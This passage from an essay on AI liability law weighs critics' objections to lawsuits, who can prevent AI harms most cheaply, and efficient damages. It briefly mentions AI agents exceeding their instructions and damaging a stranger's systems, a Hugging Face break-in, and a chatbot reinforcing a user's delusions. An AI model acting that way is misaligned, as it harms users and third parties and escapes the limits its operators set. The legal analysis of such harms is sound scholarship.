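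These differences matter more for an AI developer than for a restaurant chain, which can follow local rules in each town. A developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so it has a reason to build the model for the strictest state. Kevin Frazier, who made the AI Frontiers argument about small developers, supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation. Weil (2025) disputes that position in *The Case for AI Liability*.

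Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, also raise a problem about causation. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third puts it on a platform, and others build products on it. If courts decide only afterwards how to divide responsibility among them, none can estimate its share beforehand. They also argue that suits take years, so a precedent may concern a kind of system that no longer exists. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, shares the worry about delay but draws the opposite lesson, that courts are too slow to restrain the industry.

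Ball objects that juries overrule experts. He asks readers to imagine that regulators had called a weedkiller carcinogenic and a jury had declared it safe. Everyone would find that absurd, he says, yet juries do the reverse in cases like the Roundup litigation. One reader replied that regulators also make mistakes and that courts are a check on them. The comparison is also weaker for frontier AI, because no American agency has to approve a model before its release, so a jury would usually be weighing the developer's own judgement that the model was safe.

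### From legal costs to withheld products

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect developers to face strong financial pressure to settle any plausible claim before a verdict, because a developer pays its lawyers even when it wins. They add that the liability from a large enough disaster could bankrupt a careless developer. Frazier and Thierer contend that most of the liability system's cost goes to lawyers and administration, and that plaintiffs will use vague theories of harm to force companies to settle or withdraw their products.

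Volokh gives the clearest account of how this would make a product worse. A reporter worried about libel can check a story more carefully, but an AI company cannot check each answer its chatbot gives. The chatbot also cannot reliably tell a private person from a politician, and the law gives speakers more protection when they discuss politicians. The company's easiest precaution is therefore to make the chatbot say less about anyone. Users would lose accurate information as well as false information, about both public officials and private people. The Wan case raises the same problem for medical advice.

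Volokh also worries about competition, because a rich company can insure itself, hire the best lawyers and pay an occasional verdict, but a new rival may be unable to buy insurance at all. Ball reports similar problems when American liability expanded. Malpractice premiums rose by 30 per cent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and some towns could not get insurance and cut public services as a result. He adds that new products are especially hard to insure because insurers have no record of past accidents from which to set a price.

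But Volokh doubts that these costs justify an exemption for AI companies. People have made the same complaint about liability for many other products, and the courts have generally allowed the suits anyway, reasoning that innovation should not come at the expense of the people it injures. The threat of liability can also push companies towards designs that are both new and safe. He is most sympathetic to an exemption for careless libel, because damage to a reputation is less serious than a death in a car crash. That reasoning does little to help OpenAI in the Adams and Wan cases, which are about deaths.

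Self-driving cars are a difficult example for the critics. Frazier and Thierer say these cars are about ten times safer than human drivers, and that stricter liability could lead to more deaths by delaying them. If the figure is right, delay would be harmful. But Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that the cars became that safe while their makers remained liable for defects. Ball points to vaccines, rocket launches and cell towers as innovations that benefited from legal waivers, but these examples do not show how many products the ordinary rules have stopped. Legislators may grant waivers mainly to technologies they already value.

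Legal uncertainty can also make companies less careful. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey think it could lead some developers to be too cautious and others to neglect the risk of being sued. A company that cannot tell whether more testing would protect it in court has less reason to pay for the tests.

### What critics conclude

Ball would give tort law only a narrow role and rely more on contracts or on safe harbours, which protect firms that meet a stated standard. Frazier and Thierer prefer industry standards, disclosure and competition, but concede that some liability is necessary when defective systems cause tangible injuries. Volokh calls the choice "a hard call". Ramakrishnan and his RAND colleagues treat the cost of litigation as a reason to clarify the law and add regulation, not to abandon liability.

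Goldberg and Hansen (2025) make a narrower objection in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*. They oppose new statutes that would let private lawyers collect penalties for breaches of AI rules even when nobody was hurt. They accept lawsuits by people seeking a remedy for an injury, so their argument does not apply to ordinary negligence claims. The Fulcrum reported that the White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits.

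Ball's second reason for his conclusion fits awkwardly with the objection. He argues that liability does little to make companies guard against catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. But if developers ignored the threat of lawsuits altogether, they would not withhold products because of it. The two claims are consistent only if companies react strongly to frequent, ordinary suits and weakly to the prospect of one enormous suit. That is plausible, but it would make repeated suits a problem in cases of everyday chatbot injuries and leave tort law too weak against the worst dangers.

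### What Ball's correction changes

Ball first wrote that a manufacturer could be strictly liable for a design defect even if a safer design was impossible at the intended price. A week later, he corrected this, writing that design cases have worked more like negligence since the Third Restatement of 1998. The correction weakens that part of his argument.

The correction matters more for AI than for most products because a developer's users mostly share the same model. A complaint about the model's behaviour is therefore usually about its design, not about one faulty unit. Much of the unfairness that Ball described in the first essay disappears in states that follow the Restatement, but less of it disappears in California, where the burden of proof can fall on the manufacturer. His examples from the 1970s and 1980s also predate the change, so they are weaker evidence about lawsuits today.

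If anything, the correction strengthens Ball's complaint about juries, since weighing a design's risks against its benefits requires more judgement than deciding whether a bottle was cracked. His remaining case is mainly about who applies the standard and how much it costs to find out what it requires.

Ball also described strict product liability as unique to the United States. A reader pointed out that Britain has had it since the Consumer Protection Act of 1987, and Ball replied that he doubted the British version was as broad. If countries with similar rules have far fewer suits, the volume of American litigation may have more to do with juries, contingency fees and the rule that each side pays its own legal fees than with the definition of a defect.

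### Four separate complaints

The objection combines four complaints: there are too many suits, verdicts are inconsistent, developers are punished repeatedly for one act, and defence costs too much. A reform could address one without addressing the others.

The objection that there would be too many suits depends on premise 1, but a large number of harms is not enough to support that premise. If a model injures a thousand people through a flaw its developer should have fixed, a thousand successful claims make the developer pay for those injuries. The number of suits is excessive only if many lack merit or cost more to decide than they achieve.

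Inconsistent verdicts depend on premise 2 and can arise from as few as two suits. Suppose 100 people bring identical claims over the same design, each for $5 million, and 30 of them win. The developer pays $150 million, but it should have paid nothing if the design was reasonable and $500 million if it was unreasonable. Inconsistent verdicts can therefore make a developer pay too little as well as too much. Ball's comparison of the system to a casino, which he takes from the writer Peter Huber, is partly a complaint on behalf of plaintiffs. He says that most people with a legitimate claim get nothing while a few win a great deal.

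The complaint about repeated punishment depends on premises 2 and 3 together, and it concerns punitive damages. Compensating a second victim, whose loss is separate, does not punish the developer twice. But if a developer skips a safety test and twenty juries each decide that $10 million is the right punishment for that decision, the developer pays $200 million for something that every jury thought deserved $10 million. The Supreme Court limited this in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), which bars juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, though they may still consider that harm in judging how reprehensible the conduct was. Neither Ball nor Frazier and Thierer develop this complaint, although it fits the phrase "without limit" better than most of what they say.

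The argument from the cost of defence depends on premise 3 and does not assume that juries make mistakes. If a developer settled a thousand baseless claims for $1 million each to avoid expensive trials, it would pay $1 billion without having harmed anyone. A vague standard makes this worse, because a judge cannot easily dismiss a claim early when liability depends on what a jury finds reasonable. Legal costs also fall on the injured. A reader of Hyperdimensional argued that these costs hurt a victim more than they hurt a developer, and that the sensible response is to make lawsuits cheaper, not to free careless developers from liability.

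### Many suits or many preventable harms

The short reply is that a developer may face many suits because it causes many harms it could have prevented. A model used by hundreds of millions of people can injure more people than a ladder can, and a developer with a larger business should expect to pay more in total.

Repeated payouts also do not show that the law has failed. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* uses the example of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to farmers' crops. Banning trains would prevent the fires but would also lose all the benefits of the trains. If the railway is liable, it can keep running, pay for the fires and pass some of the cost on to its customers. The trains may still be worth running even if farmers bring claims every summer.

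The example assumes that the railway pays for the damage its sparks do and little more. The critics' strongest point is that a developer may also have to pay for harm it did not cause, be punished more than once for the same conduct, and pay lawyers in cases it should never have had to defend. Counting lawsuits does not distinguish these costs from compensation for harm that the developer could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

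## Who can prevent AI harm most cheaply

The railway could fit better spark guards, or the farmers could plant something that burns less easily, such as clover. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, one of the scholars behind strict product liability, argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the least cost avoider, the party who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If clover costs less than spark guards, the farmers are the least cost avoiders and would bear the loss.

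The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the choice of who is liable would not affect efficiency if people could bargain for free. If the railway were liable and clover were the cheapest solution, the railway would pay the farmers to plant it. If the farmers bore the loss and spark guards were cheaper, they would pay the railway to fit them. But real bargaining is expensive. A railway can at least find the farmers along its line, but OpenAI could not have negotiated in advance with everyone who might live with a delusional user. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, John Wentworth therefore wants the law to make such bargains unnecessary, which usually means placing liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

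Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff turned the idea into a test for courts in 1972. A court would ask which party was in the better position to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The jury would only have to identify the party who should have made the comparison, rather than make it itself as Hand's formula requires. That party may still decide that a precaution costs too much and pay for the accidents instead.

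The least cost avoider may not be the party at fault, the party who caused the harm in the ordinary sense, or the party best able to pay. If sparks from a train burn wheat planted beside a railway, the farmer may be the least cost avoider, even though he did nothing wrong and the sparks came from the train. OpenAI has far more money than the people its users might hurt, but a court cannot infer from this what OpenAI could have done to protect them.

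Legal rules have tended to change when technology changed who the least cost avoider was, meaning the party who could prevent harm most cheaply. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, gives the example of twentieth-century production, whose growing complexity encouraged strict product liability. He expects generative AI to change the cost of suing more than the identity of the least cost avoider. That is plausible when AI helps a professional do familiar work faster, but less so when a chatbot advises people who would otherwise have asked a doctor.

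### When several parties should take care

Often more than one party should act. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its warehouse, and the agent's mistakes do $1 million of damage a year to the company's own equipment. The developer could halve the damage by spending $200,000 on testing. The company could halve it by spending $100,000 on supervision. If both acted, the damage would fall to $250,000 a year.

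| Who takes care | Cost of precautions | Remaining damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer only | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Company only | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $250,000 | $550,000 |

The company can prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer, but the best result requires the company to supervise the agent and the developer to test it. If either one bears the whole loss, the other has no reason to do its part. The two could solve this with a contract. Negligence law can also solve it by making the developer liable only when it skips the testing. The developer will then test, and the company will supervise because it still bears the remaining damage. Strict liability can achieve the same result if courts deny damages to victims who were careless themselves.

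These solutions require courts to know what each party should have done. One commenter on Wentworth's post described the usual approach, which is to list the precautions a manufacturer can reasonably take and hold it liable only if it missed a relevant one. The commenter conceded that such lists are imperfect but thought them better than placing the whole loss on one party. Wentworth distrusts them because they encourage precautions that look good in court. He argues that doctors who fear malpractice suits order unnecessary tests while hospitals neglect hand-washing. He would make hospitals liable for any harm that occurs in their care, perhaps with a reduction for the normal death rate or for patients who arrive with an obvious problem. Another commenter replied that a hospital would face $2.5 million in expected liability for admitting a crash victim with a 20 per cent chance of dying even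 with the best treatment. A reduction could lower that figure, but somebody would have to estimate the victim's chances on arrival, the kind of judgement Wentworth hoped to avoid.

The involvement of many parties does not excuse any one of them. *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier, 2024) compares software companies with restaurants. People hold restaurants responsible for the food they serve, even though suppliers, cooks and refrigerators can all contribute to food poisoning and no restaurant can eliminate every risk.

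### Delusions and unchecked advice

The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, known as the least cost avoider, varies a great deal from one AI harm to another. This supports the mixture of liability rules that Abraham and Sharkey favour in *Untangling AI Liability*, even though tort law has been moving towards a single standard of care for centuries.

If the estate's account in the Adams case is right, Soelberg could not have protected himself or his mother. Using a chatbot carefully means noticing when it is wrong, which a person with paranoid delusions may be unable to do. His mother could have sought help for him, but only if she had known what the chatbot was telling him. OpenAI could have trained the model to question his beliefs or to end conversations that kept feeding them. That would take engineering time and annoy some users, such as novelists writing about paranoid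 characters, but OpenAI would need to make the change only once. If another company had built a companion app on the model, that company could also have limited the length of conversations.

The developer, or the company that runs the chatbot, is therefore probably the least cost avoider of whatever harm the chatbot adds. It may not be the least cost avoider of the killing as a whole, because a doctor might have had a better chance of preventing it.

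When a chatbot gives false legal or medical advice, the least cost avoider depends on who the user is. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Pearson (2026) asks readers to put themselves in his position and consider whether the user or the developer should be liable. Schwartz was the least cost avoider, because he could have looked up the cases in a legal database within minutes, and his profession expected him to. To check advice about her epilepsy medicine, however, Bowen Wan would have needed a doctor and a reason to doubt the advice, while her parents say that OpenAI already knew how to build the guardrail.

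Wentworth argues that when millions of people use a product, some will certainly be careless, so only a better design can prevent the accidents. He tells of an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on one lever. The same reasoning applies to checking a chatbot's answers. If checking an answer takes $5 of a user's time, a $2 million fix that made checking unnecessary would pay for itself after 400,000 answers.

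No known fix completely stops chatbots from inventing facts, but narrower fixes exist. For example, a company that sells a legal research tool can have software look up every citation before a lawyer sees it. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* concludes that either the developer or the adviser may well be the party that can prevent negligent legal and financial advice most cheaply. Clients usually cannot check the advice, so the realistic choice is between those two.

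The least cost avoider can also change over time. Pearson imagines someone who unknowingly posts a chatbot's false statements on a blog and faces defamation suits. The blogger could have checked the statements before posting them, while the person defamed had no way to prevent the harm. The developer could not have checked every answer in advance, as Volokh observes. But after a complaint, it can often block that particular falsehood at little cost.

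### Users who mean harm

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime could prevent the harm simply by not committing the crime. Product law once gave manufacturers broad protection in such cases. Richard Epstein's *Products Liability: The Gathering Storm* (1977, hosted by the Cato Institute) explains that a plaintiff could recover if a Coke bottle exploded as he opened it, but not if someone else had made it dangerous by shaking it. It quotes Traynor's 1944 view that a manufacturer should answer for its product's safety "in normal and proper use". Courts have since allowed some claims over misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen.

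Wentworth would go much further and treat deliberate misuse like carelessness. Somebody will misuse any widely available product, and in his view only the manufacturer can reduce how often that happens.

One commenter replied that this argument ignores the difference between carelessness and malice. A safer design spares millions of careful users the effort of constant attention. Refraining from malice takes no effort, so a design that prevents malicious use saves people none, and it is hard to build because malicious users can study the finished product and adapt. The commenter would therefore hold the person who asks an AI for a fake report liable for it. Malicious users can also do almost unlimited damage, so liability for a single attack could bankrupt a company whose product does much more good than harm.

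Wentworth then changed his proposal. The manufacturer would pay the victim and could recover the money from the wrongdoer. It would bear the loss mainly when the wrongdoer could not pay, as when a gunman with few savings kills several people. Wentworth thinks this would give gun sellers a reason to know their customers. The commenter saw no reason to make the manufacturer next to bear the loss after the wrongdoer, since victims can often protect themselves more cheaply. For example, locking an heirloom in a vault costs less than making a backpack that cannot carry stolen goods.

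Another commenter explained why higher prices may not reduce harm. Suppose a $20,000 car has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and its manufacturer must pay $10 million for each death. The price rises by $1,000, so people buy fewer cars and fewer people die. If aircraft manufacturers had to pay for terrorist attacks, the price of flying would also rise, but the number of terrorists would not change.

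For AI, the strength of this objection depends on what the criminal gets from the model. If the Florida State University gunman received only facts he could have found with any search engine, a refusal would have prevented nothing, and a rule requiring refusals would have denied honest users useful answers. If someone asks for help designing a pathogen, a refusal could prevent great harm while affecting very few honest users. The victims of either crime could do little to protect themselves. A company that offers the model to its own customers could check who they are before allowing risky uses.

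Some of Wentworth's critics also argued that a model, like a chainsaw, cannot detect when someone is misusing it. That argument was stronger in 2023, when they made it, than it is now. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account about eight months before the shooting. Reporting that one account to the police would have taken almost no effort, but a rule requiring OpenAI to report every similar account would lead the police to investigate many harmless people.

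### Strangers and agents

When an AI agent damages a stranger's computer system, the least cost avoider depends on what went wrong. If a company gave the agent an administrator's password it didn't need, the company could have avoided the damage at no cost by withholding the password. If the agent tends to exceed its instructions, the developer is better placed to discover this, because it can study the agent over thousands of test runs. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that neither developers nor deployers can entirely foresee what such systems will do.

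A third party should protect its system against human hackers anyway, but it cannot prepare for a particular agent it has never heard of. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so Hugging Face was the only other party that could have taken precautions.

A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* compares AI agents with farm animals. A farmer whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land must pay for the damage, though he has not trespassed himself. The comparison suggests that the company using the agent should pay. But a small business knows much less about a model it rents than a farmer knows about his animals.

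The stranger in these cases has no contract with the developer. Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a product's price does not reflect the risk it creates for people outside the sale. Ball proposed in his second Hyperdimensional essay that AI companies and their customers should divide most risks by contract, and readers responded with a similar point. One thought he had missed the central question of what should happen when a careless developer injures someone who never agreed to anything. Either the developer or the victim has to bear the loss, so leaving it with the victim is also a policy choice. The reader considered this inefficient because the developer could have spent more on safety, while the victim could have done little. A second reader was happy to leave users to their contracts but worried about harm to strangers that the user could not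 have foreseen, and about deliberate misuse by people too poor to pay damages.

Ball answered that safety advocates "myopically obsess about third party harm". He accepted that contracts do not address catastrophes and may not address some other injuries to strangers, but he suspected that those injuries were relatively rare. He also argued that contracts can help with some harms to strangers, and suggested, for example, that they could include compensation for bystanders. But the bystanders would have no say in the amount.

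Adams and the victims of both shootings were hurt by someone else's use of ChatGPT, but the cases that reach the news are a poor sample, and neither side offered figures. If Ball is right that such injuries are rare, they cannot produce an endless series of suits, so his answer weakens the repeated-suits objection in these cases. He would reply that lawyers stretch narrow categories of liability until they cover ordinary business, as he believes they have done before. That is a reason to worry about how courts would apply the rule, but it does not answer the first reader's point that the developer could have prevented the harm more easily than the stranger.

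### Altered open weights

Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights, and someone downloads them, removes the safeguards and uses the model to hurt people. That person could have prevented the harm simply by not misusing the model, but may be anonymous or abroad. A website that hosts the altered model can delete it, though other copies will survive. The victims may never learn which model was used. The developer can no longer recall the weights or monitor their use.

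The developer had its best chance to prevent harm before it published the model. It could have tested how easily others could remove the safeguards, filtered dangerous material out of the training data, or kept the weights private. Keeping the weights private would cause the greatest loss to society, because researchers and small companies would lose a model that they use harmlessly. The developer is therefore a plausible least cost avoider of severe dangers that it could have foreseen at release and that nobody could contain afterwards, but a much less plausible one for a common fraud that the altered model made slightly easier.

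One of Wentworth's critics objected that a model such as Meta's Llama 2 is a component, like steel, rather than a product. Other companies turn it into tutoring apps or customer-service robots, and nobody expects steel companies to insure against the misuse of steel. Wentworth replied that businesses often negotiate over who will bear such risks when they place a large order. That answers the objection for a model that one company licenses to another, but people who download free weights do not negotiate.

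In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which appears in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, New York's highest court held Buick liable for a defective wheel it had bought from another manufacturer. Buick could have inspected the wheel before fitting it. A company that builds an app on a frontier model can likewise test the app, and it knows what its customers want to do. But a hidden flaw in the model would be much harder to detect than a bad wheel. The ruling also does not excuse the maker of a defective component.

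The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* rejects a similar comparison between AI models and electric motors, whose makers cannot control what buyers do with them. It points out that consumer chatbots result from thousands of design decisions. This argument is convincing for ChatGPT but less so for models with published weights, since other people can undo some of those decisions.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes making developers strictly and exclusively liable for disasters too large to insure, mainly because he considers them the least cost avoiders. He also thinks that holding a few rich, well-informed companies responsible would make the system cheaper to run and give clearer incentives. As in the warehouse example, the drawback is that companies that adapt or deploy a model would owe nothing, so they would have less reason to be careful.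 A developer could write safety conditions into its contracts with paying customers, but it would struggle to enforce them against people who download its weights. Exclusive liability would therefore give developers a strong reason to keep their most dangerous models private.

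## How many suits and how large a judgment would be efficient

Finding that a developer could have prevented a harm most cheaply determines who should pay, but not how often or how much. Economists address those two questions with a simple model that expresses Calabresi's aim for accident law mathematically.

Say that a developer spends x dollars a year on care. People use its product N times a year, and each use has a probability p(x) of causing a harm worth h dollars, where p falls as x rises. The developer should then expect N·p(x) harms a year, and the total cost to society is

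x + N·p(x)·h.

The efficient x minimises this total. Some harms remain even then, because preventing them would cost more than they do.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's chatbot would cause 20 serious injuries a year without extra precautions. Each injury is a loss of $5 million, for a total of $100 million. A testing and monitoring programme that costs $60 million a year would cut the injuries to four, a loss of $20 million. Society's total cost, including the programme, would fall from $100 million to $80 million, so the developer should run the programme. The example assumes that no other precaution is worth its cost.

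### Suits under strict liability and under negligence

Under strict liability the developer pays for every injury it causes. If all the victims sue and each recovers exactly $5 million, the developer's costs equal society's, which are $100 million a year without the programme and $80 million with it. The developer therefore runs the programme, and four victims a year still sue and win. Those suits are consistent with efficient care, because the developer is paying for injuries that were not worth preventing, as the railway paid the farmers. If ten times as many people used the chatbot at the same risk, a developer taking the right amount of care would lose 40 suits a year.

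Negligence under Hand's formula also leads developers to adopt the programme. It costs $60 million and prevents $80 million of harm, so omitting it is negligent. If courts make no mistakes, a developer without the programme owes $100 million a year and a developer with it owes nothing. The four remaining victims have no claim, and if they know this they do not sue.

Under strict liability, a developer can take efficient care and still lose many suits. Under negligence, many successful suits are the right response to a developer that is still careless, but a careful developer should lose none if courts make no errors. So if a careful developer keeps losing design cases in states that judge designs by something close to Hand's formula, the most likely explanation is that the verdicts are mistaken.

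Even a careful developer would probably face some claims, because outsiders cannot see how careful it has been. Spier (1997), in *A Note on the Divergence between the Private and the Social Motive*, modelled a negligence rule under which the injurer knows its own level of care and the victim does not. If victims assumed that every firm was careful, they would settle for very little, and firms would have less reason to take care. In her model, firms therefore take due care only some of the time, and victims sometimes demand a high settlement and sometimes a low one. Her assumption about what each side knows fits AI developers well, since almost nobody outside a company knows how thoroughly it tested a model. The statutes that make developers publish their safety protocols should give outsiders a little more information.

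The two rules also differ over who bears the $20 million loss from the last four injuries. Negligence leaves it with the victims, while strict liability shifts it to the developer, which may pass it on in its prices or decide that the product is not worth offering. This is why Weil wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

### When only some victims sue

All of this assumes that every victim sues, but many people never learn that a model contributed to their injury, and others cannot find a lawyer. If only one victim in four sues under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $25 million a year in damages without the programme and $5 million with it. The programme would save $20 million in damages but cost $60 million, so the developer would not adopt it. More than three quarters of the victims would have to sue for the programme to save the developer money. Under negligence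 the threshold is 60 per cent, because a careful developer escapes liability for all the injuries, including the four it could not sensibly prevent.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, propose raising damages to make up for the missing suits. The court divides the harm by the chance that the injurer will have to pay for it. If that chance is one in four, each victim who sues receives $20 million, of which $5 million is compensation and $15 million is punitive. The developer again expects to pay $100 million in damages without the programme and $20 million with it, as if everyone had sued, so it runs the programme. A multiplier slightly above three would have been enough to make the developer run this programme, but a multiplier of four gives it the right incentive whatever a precaution costs.

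They conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The more victims sue, the smaller the multiplier should be, which is awkward for anyone who wants both many suits and large punitive awards. If all 20 victims sued and each recovered $20 million, the developer would pay $400 million for $100 million of harm. Even with the programme, it would pay $80 million a year for the four remaining injuries, so it might spend $50 million to prevent $20 million of harm, or withdraw a useful chatbot.

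Juries are poorly placed to set the right multiplier because each one hears a single case, often years before anyone knows how many other victims will sue. A large award also attracts more claims, so a multiplier of four could be correct for the first case and excessive by the tenth. Some states take a share of punitive awards, which makes suing less attractive to later plaintiffs without reducing what the defendant pays.

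American courts do not use this formula. They require especially bad conduct before awarding punitive damages, and Calandrillo (2012), a law professor, sees no justification for that requirement. He argues that a defendant that has escaped paying earlier victims should owe punitive damages even if it did nothing egregious, and even if it escaped by luck. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive conduct can deter too much and raise prices. His approach would be hard to explain to a jury, because a developer that recklessly ignored warnings about suicidal users would owe no punitive damages if every bereaved family sued, while one that made an ordinary mistake would owe them if most of its victims never learned that it had harmed them.

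According to Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, the Supreme Court has "all but rejected" deterrence, the economists' rationale for punitive damages, and has put more weight on punishment, though states remain free to adopt deterrence as a goal of their own law. *Philip Morris v. Williams* is a particular obstacle to the multiplier, which charges a defendant for harm to people outside the case. The Court also indicated in *State Farm* that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is only three times the compensation, but the formula would require 19 times if one victim in 20 sued.

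### What lawyers add to the cost

So far the suits have cost nothing to bring or defend. Suppose instead that liability is strict, every victim is ready to sue, and each suit costs each side $1 million. A victim who can win $5 million still sues. The developer runs the programme, because each injury now costs it $6 million in damages and legal costs. Society pays $80 million for precautions and injuries, as before, plus $8 million in legal costs for four suits. The total of $88 million is still less than the $100 million that society would pay if nobody could sue and the developer did not run the programme.

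If each side spends $3 million on a suit, each victim still gains $2 million by suing, and the developer still runs the programme. But legal costs are now $24 million, and the total cost is $104 million. Society would be better off without any liability, even though the law has made the developer careful.

| Legal cost per side, per suit | Suits a year | Precautions and injuries | Legal costs | Total |
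|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | $80 million | $0 | $80 million |
| $1 million | 4 | $80 million | $8 million | $88 million |
| $2.5 million | 4 | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| $3 million | 4 | $80 million | $24 million | $104 million |
| $6 million | 0 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

Suits stop being worthwhile for society once they cost each side $2.5 million, but victims keep bringing them until the cost per side reaches $5 million, so there is too much litigation between those two figures. Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, attributed this tendency to plaintiffs considering only their own legal expenses and not the defendant's.

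A second difference is that the plaintiff sues for the money she expects to win, while society gains from how the prospect of suits changes defendants' behaviour. Shavell showed that this social gain can be larger or smaller than hers. If the developer in the example could do nothing to prevent the 20 injuries, all 20 victims would still sue under strict liability. If each side spent $1 million per suit, the suits would cost $40 million a year without making anyone safer.

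An example with too few suits is just as easy to construct. Suppose a fault in an AI accounting tool costs 10,000 small businesses $2,000 each, or $20 million in all, and a $1 million repair would prevent every loss. If suing costs more than $2,000, no business sues and the developer does not make the repair. If the businesses could credibly threaten to sue, the developer would make the repair and there would be no losses to sue over. In this model, liability is most valuable when the threat of a suit prevents the harm, so a count of cases in court misses much of what liability achieves.

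*The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell 1997) extended the argument to later stages of a case. A family's lawyer might spend $500,000 on another expert in chatbot design, and the developer might spend the same on a rebuttal. If the two experts cancel each other out, the sides have spent $1 million without changing the verdict. Settling saves both sides the cost of trial, but, as in *Garcia*, they have no reason to consider what others would learn from a judgment. Parties also settle too often in Spier's model.

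These results explain why lawmakers discourage suits with some policies and encourage them with others. In *The Level of Litigation*, Shavell gives ceilings on damages and legal aid as examples, and he does not treat either approach as generally correct. For AI developers, the model suggests asking, for each kind of claim, how much more care the threat of suits would lead developers to take and how much in legal fees it would take to make that threat credible.

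Courts cannot judge case by case whether lawsuits prevent enough harm to justify their cost. By the time a victim sues, the injury has happened and the developer has already chosen how much care to take. If a judge refused to hear the case because it would cost more than the harm it could still prevent, developers would come to expect such refusals and would have less reason to be careful in the future. A legislature can better make this comparison when it decides which kinds of harm people can sue over.

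### When a large judgment is efficient

If every victim recovers, the efficient judgment equals the harm, however large. An award of $500 million is right for a careless accident that did $500 million of damage, but $20 million is four times too much for a $5 million injury. The developer's ability to pay does not change the efficient amount, although a developer that cannot pay in full will not be fully deterred.

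It matters whether the developer was the least cost avoider. If courts made OpenAI pay for briefs that cite invented cases, like Steven Schwartz's, lawyers would have less reason to check their citations. A bigger award would only lead OpenAI to spend more on a problem that lawyers could solve with almost no effort.

The award should also match the harm, which is difficult when someone has died. Wrongful death claims mostly compensate relatives for what they have lost. Adams was 83, so her family probably lost little income, and much of any award will depend on harms that have no market price. If the court values those at very little, developers will have too little reason to protect elderly people. To decide which safety measures are worth paying for, American transport officials have valued preventing one death at about $12.5 million, whatever the person earned.

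Damages for pain and suffering raise a separate problem. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, point out that a manufacturer recovers the cost of these damages through its prices, so customers in effect have to buy insurance against pain, which most people do not choose to buy on its own. But if the developer does not pay for pain, it will spend too little on preventing it. For customers, no amount of damages fully solves both problems. The conflict is much smaller for strangers like Adams, who were not paying for the product and so were not buying insurance with it.

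Finally, suits must change developers' behaviour enough to justify the legal costs. In the example, the programme saved society $20 million a year, so it was worth spending up to that much on lawyers. If an equally effective precaution had cost $10 million, it would have been worth spending up to $70 million a year. Expensive litigation is easiest to justify when a company has failed to take a cheap precaution, as the Wan family says OpenAI did when it limited the guardrails on medical advice.

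### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

The model so far leaves out the chatbot's benefits, including the benefits to the public that lead Ramakrishnan to prefer negligence.

Suppose the developer in the example earns $70 million a year from the chatbot, before paying for precautions or damages, and the chatbot also brings $50 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for them. With the programme in place, the chatbot is worth $120 million a year to society and costs $80 million. Under strict liability the developer would pay the full $80 million and lose $10 million a year, so it would withdraw the chatbot, and society would lose the $40 million net benefit. Under negligence it would pay only the $60 million for the programme and would keep the chatbot running.

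Without the $50 million of outside benefits, the chatbot is worth $70 million and costs society $80 million, so the developer should withdraw it. Strict liability would lead the developer to do so, but negligence would not. Negligence works like a subsidy equal to the harm that victims bear themselves, in this case $20 million, and that amount would match the benefits the developer cannot charge for only by chance. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore depends on those benefits being large. He argues that they are likely to be large for general-purpose models, as they were for computers and the internet.

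An English court took the opposite view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), where sparks from a steam engine had set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if the owner's earnings could not cover the damage, the engine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That is persuasive if the owner's earnings reflect everything the engine is worth. The reasoning can fail badly for vaccines, because they also protect people who never take them, and the manufacturer's earnings don't reflect that benefit. Like Ball, Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some vaccines off the market, and he cites research finding that the market recovered after Congress shielded manufacturers.

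He is most concerned about misuse. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a novice becomes a capable hacker and steals the contents of a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although its model had only taught programming well. In another example, a university obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains the model to diagnose rare diseases. Making the original developer pay for a wrong diagnosis would discourage it from sharing its models with universities.

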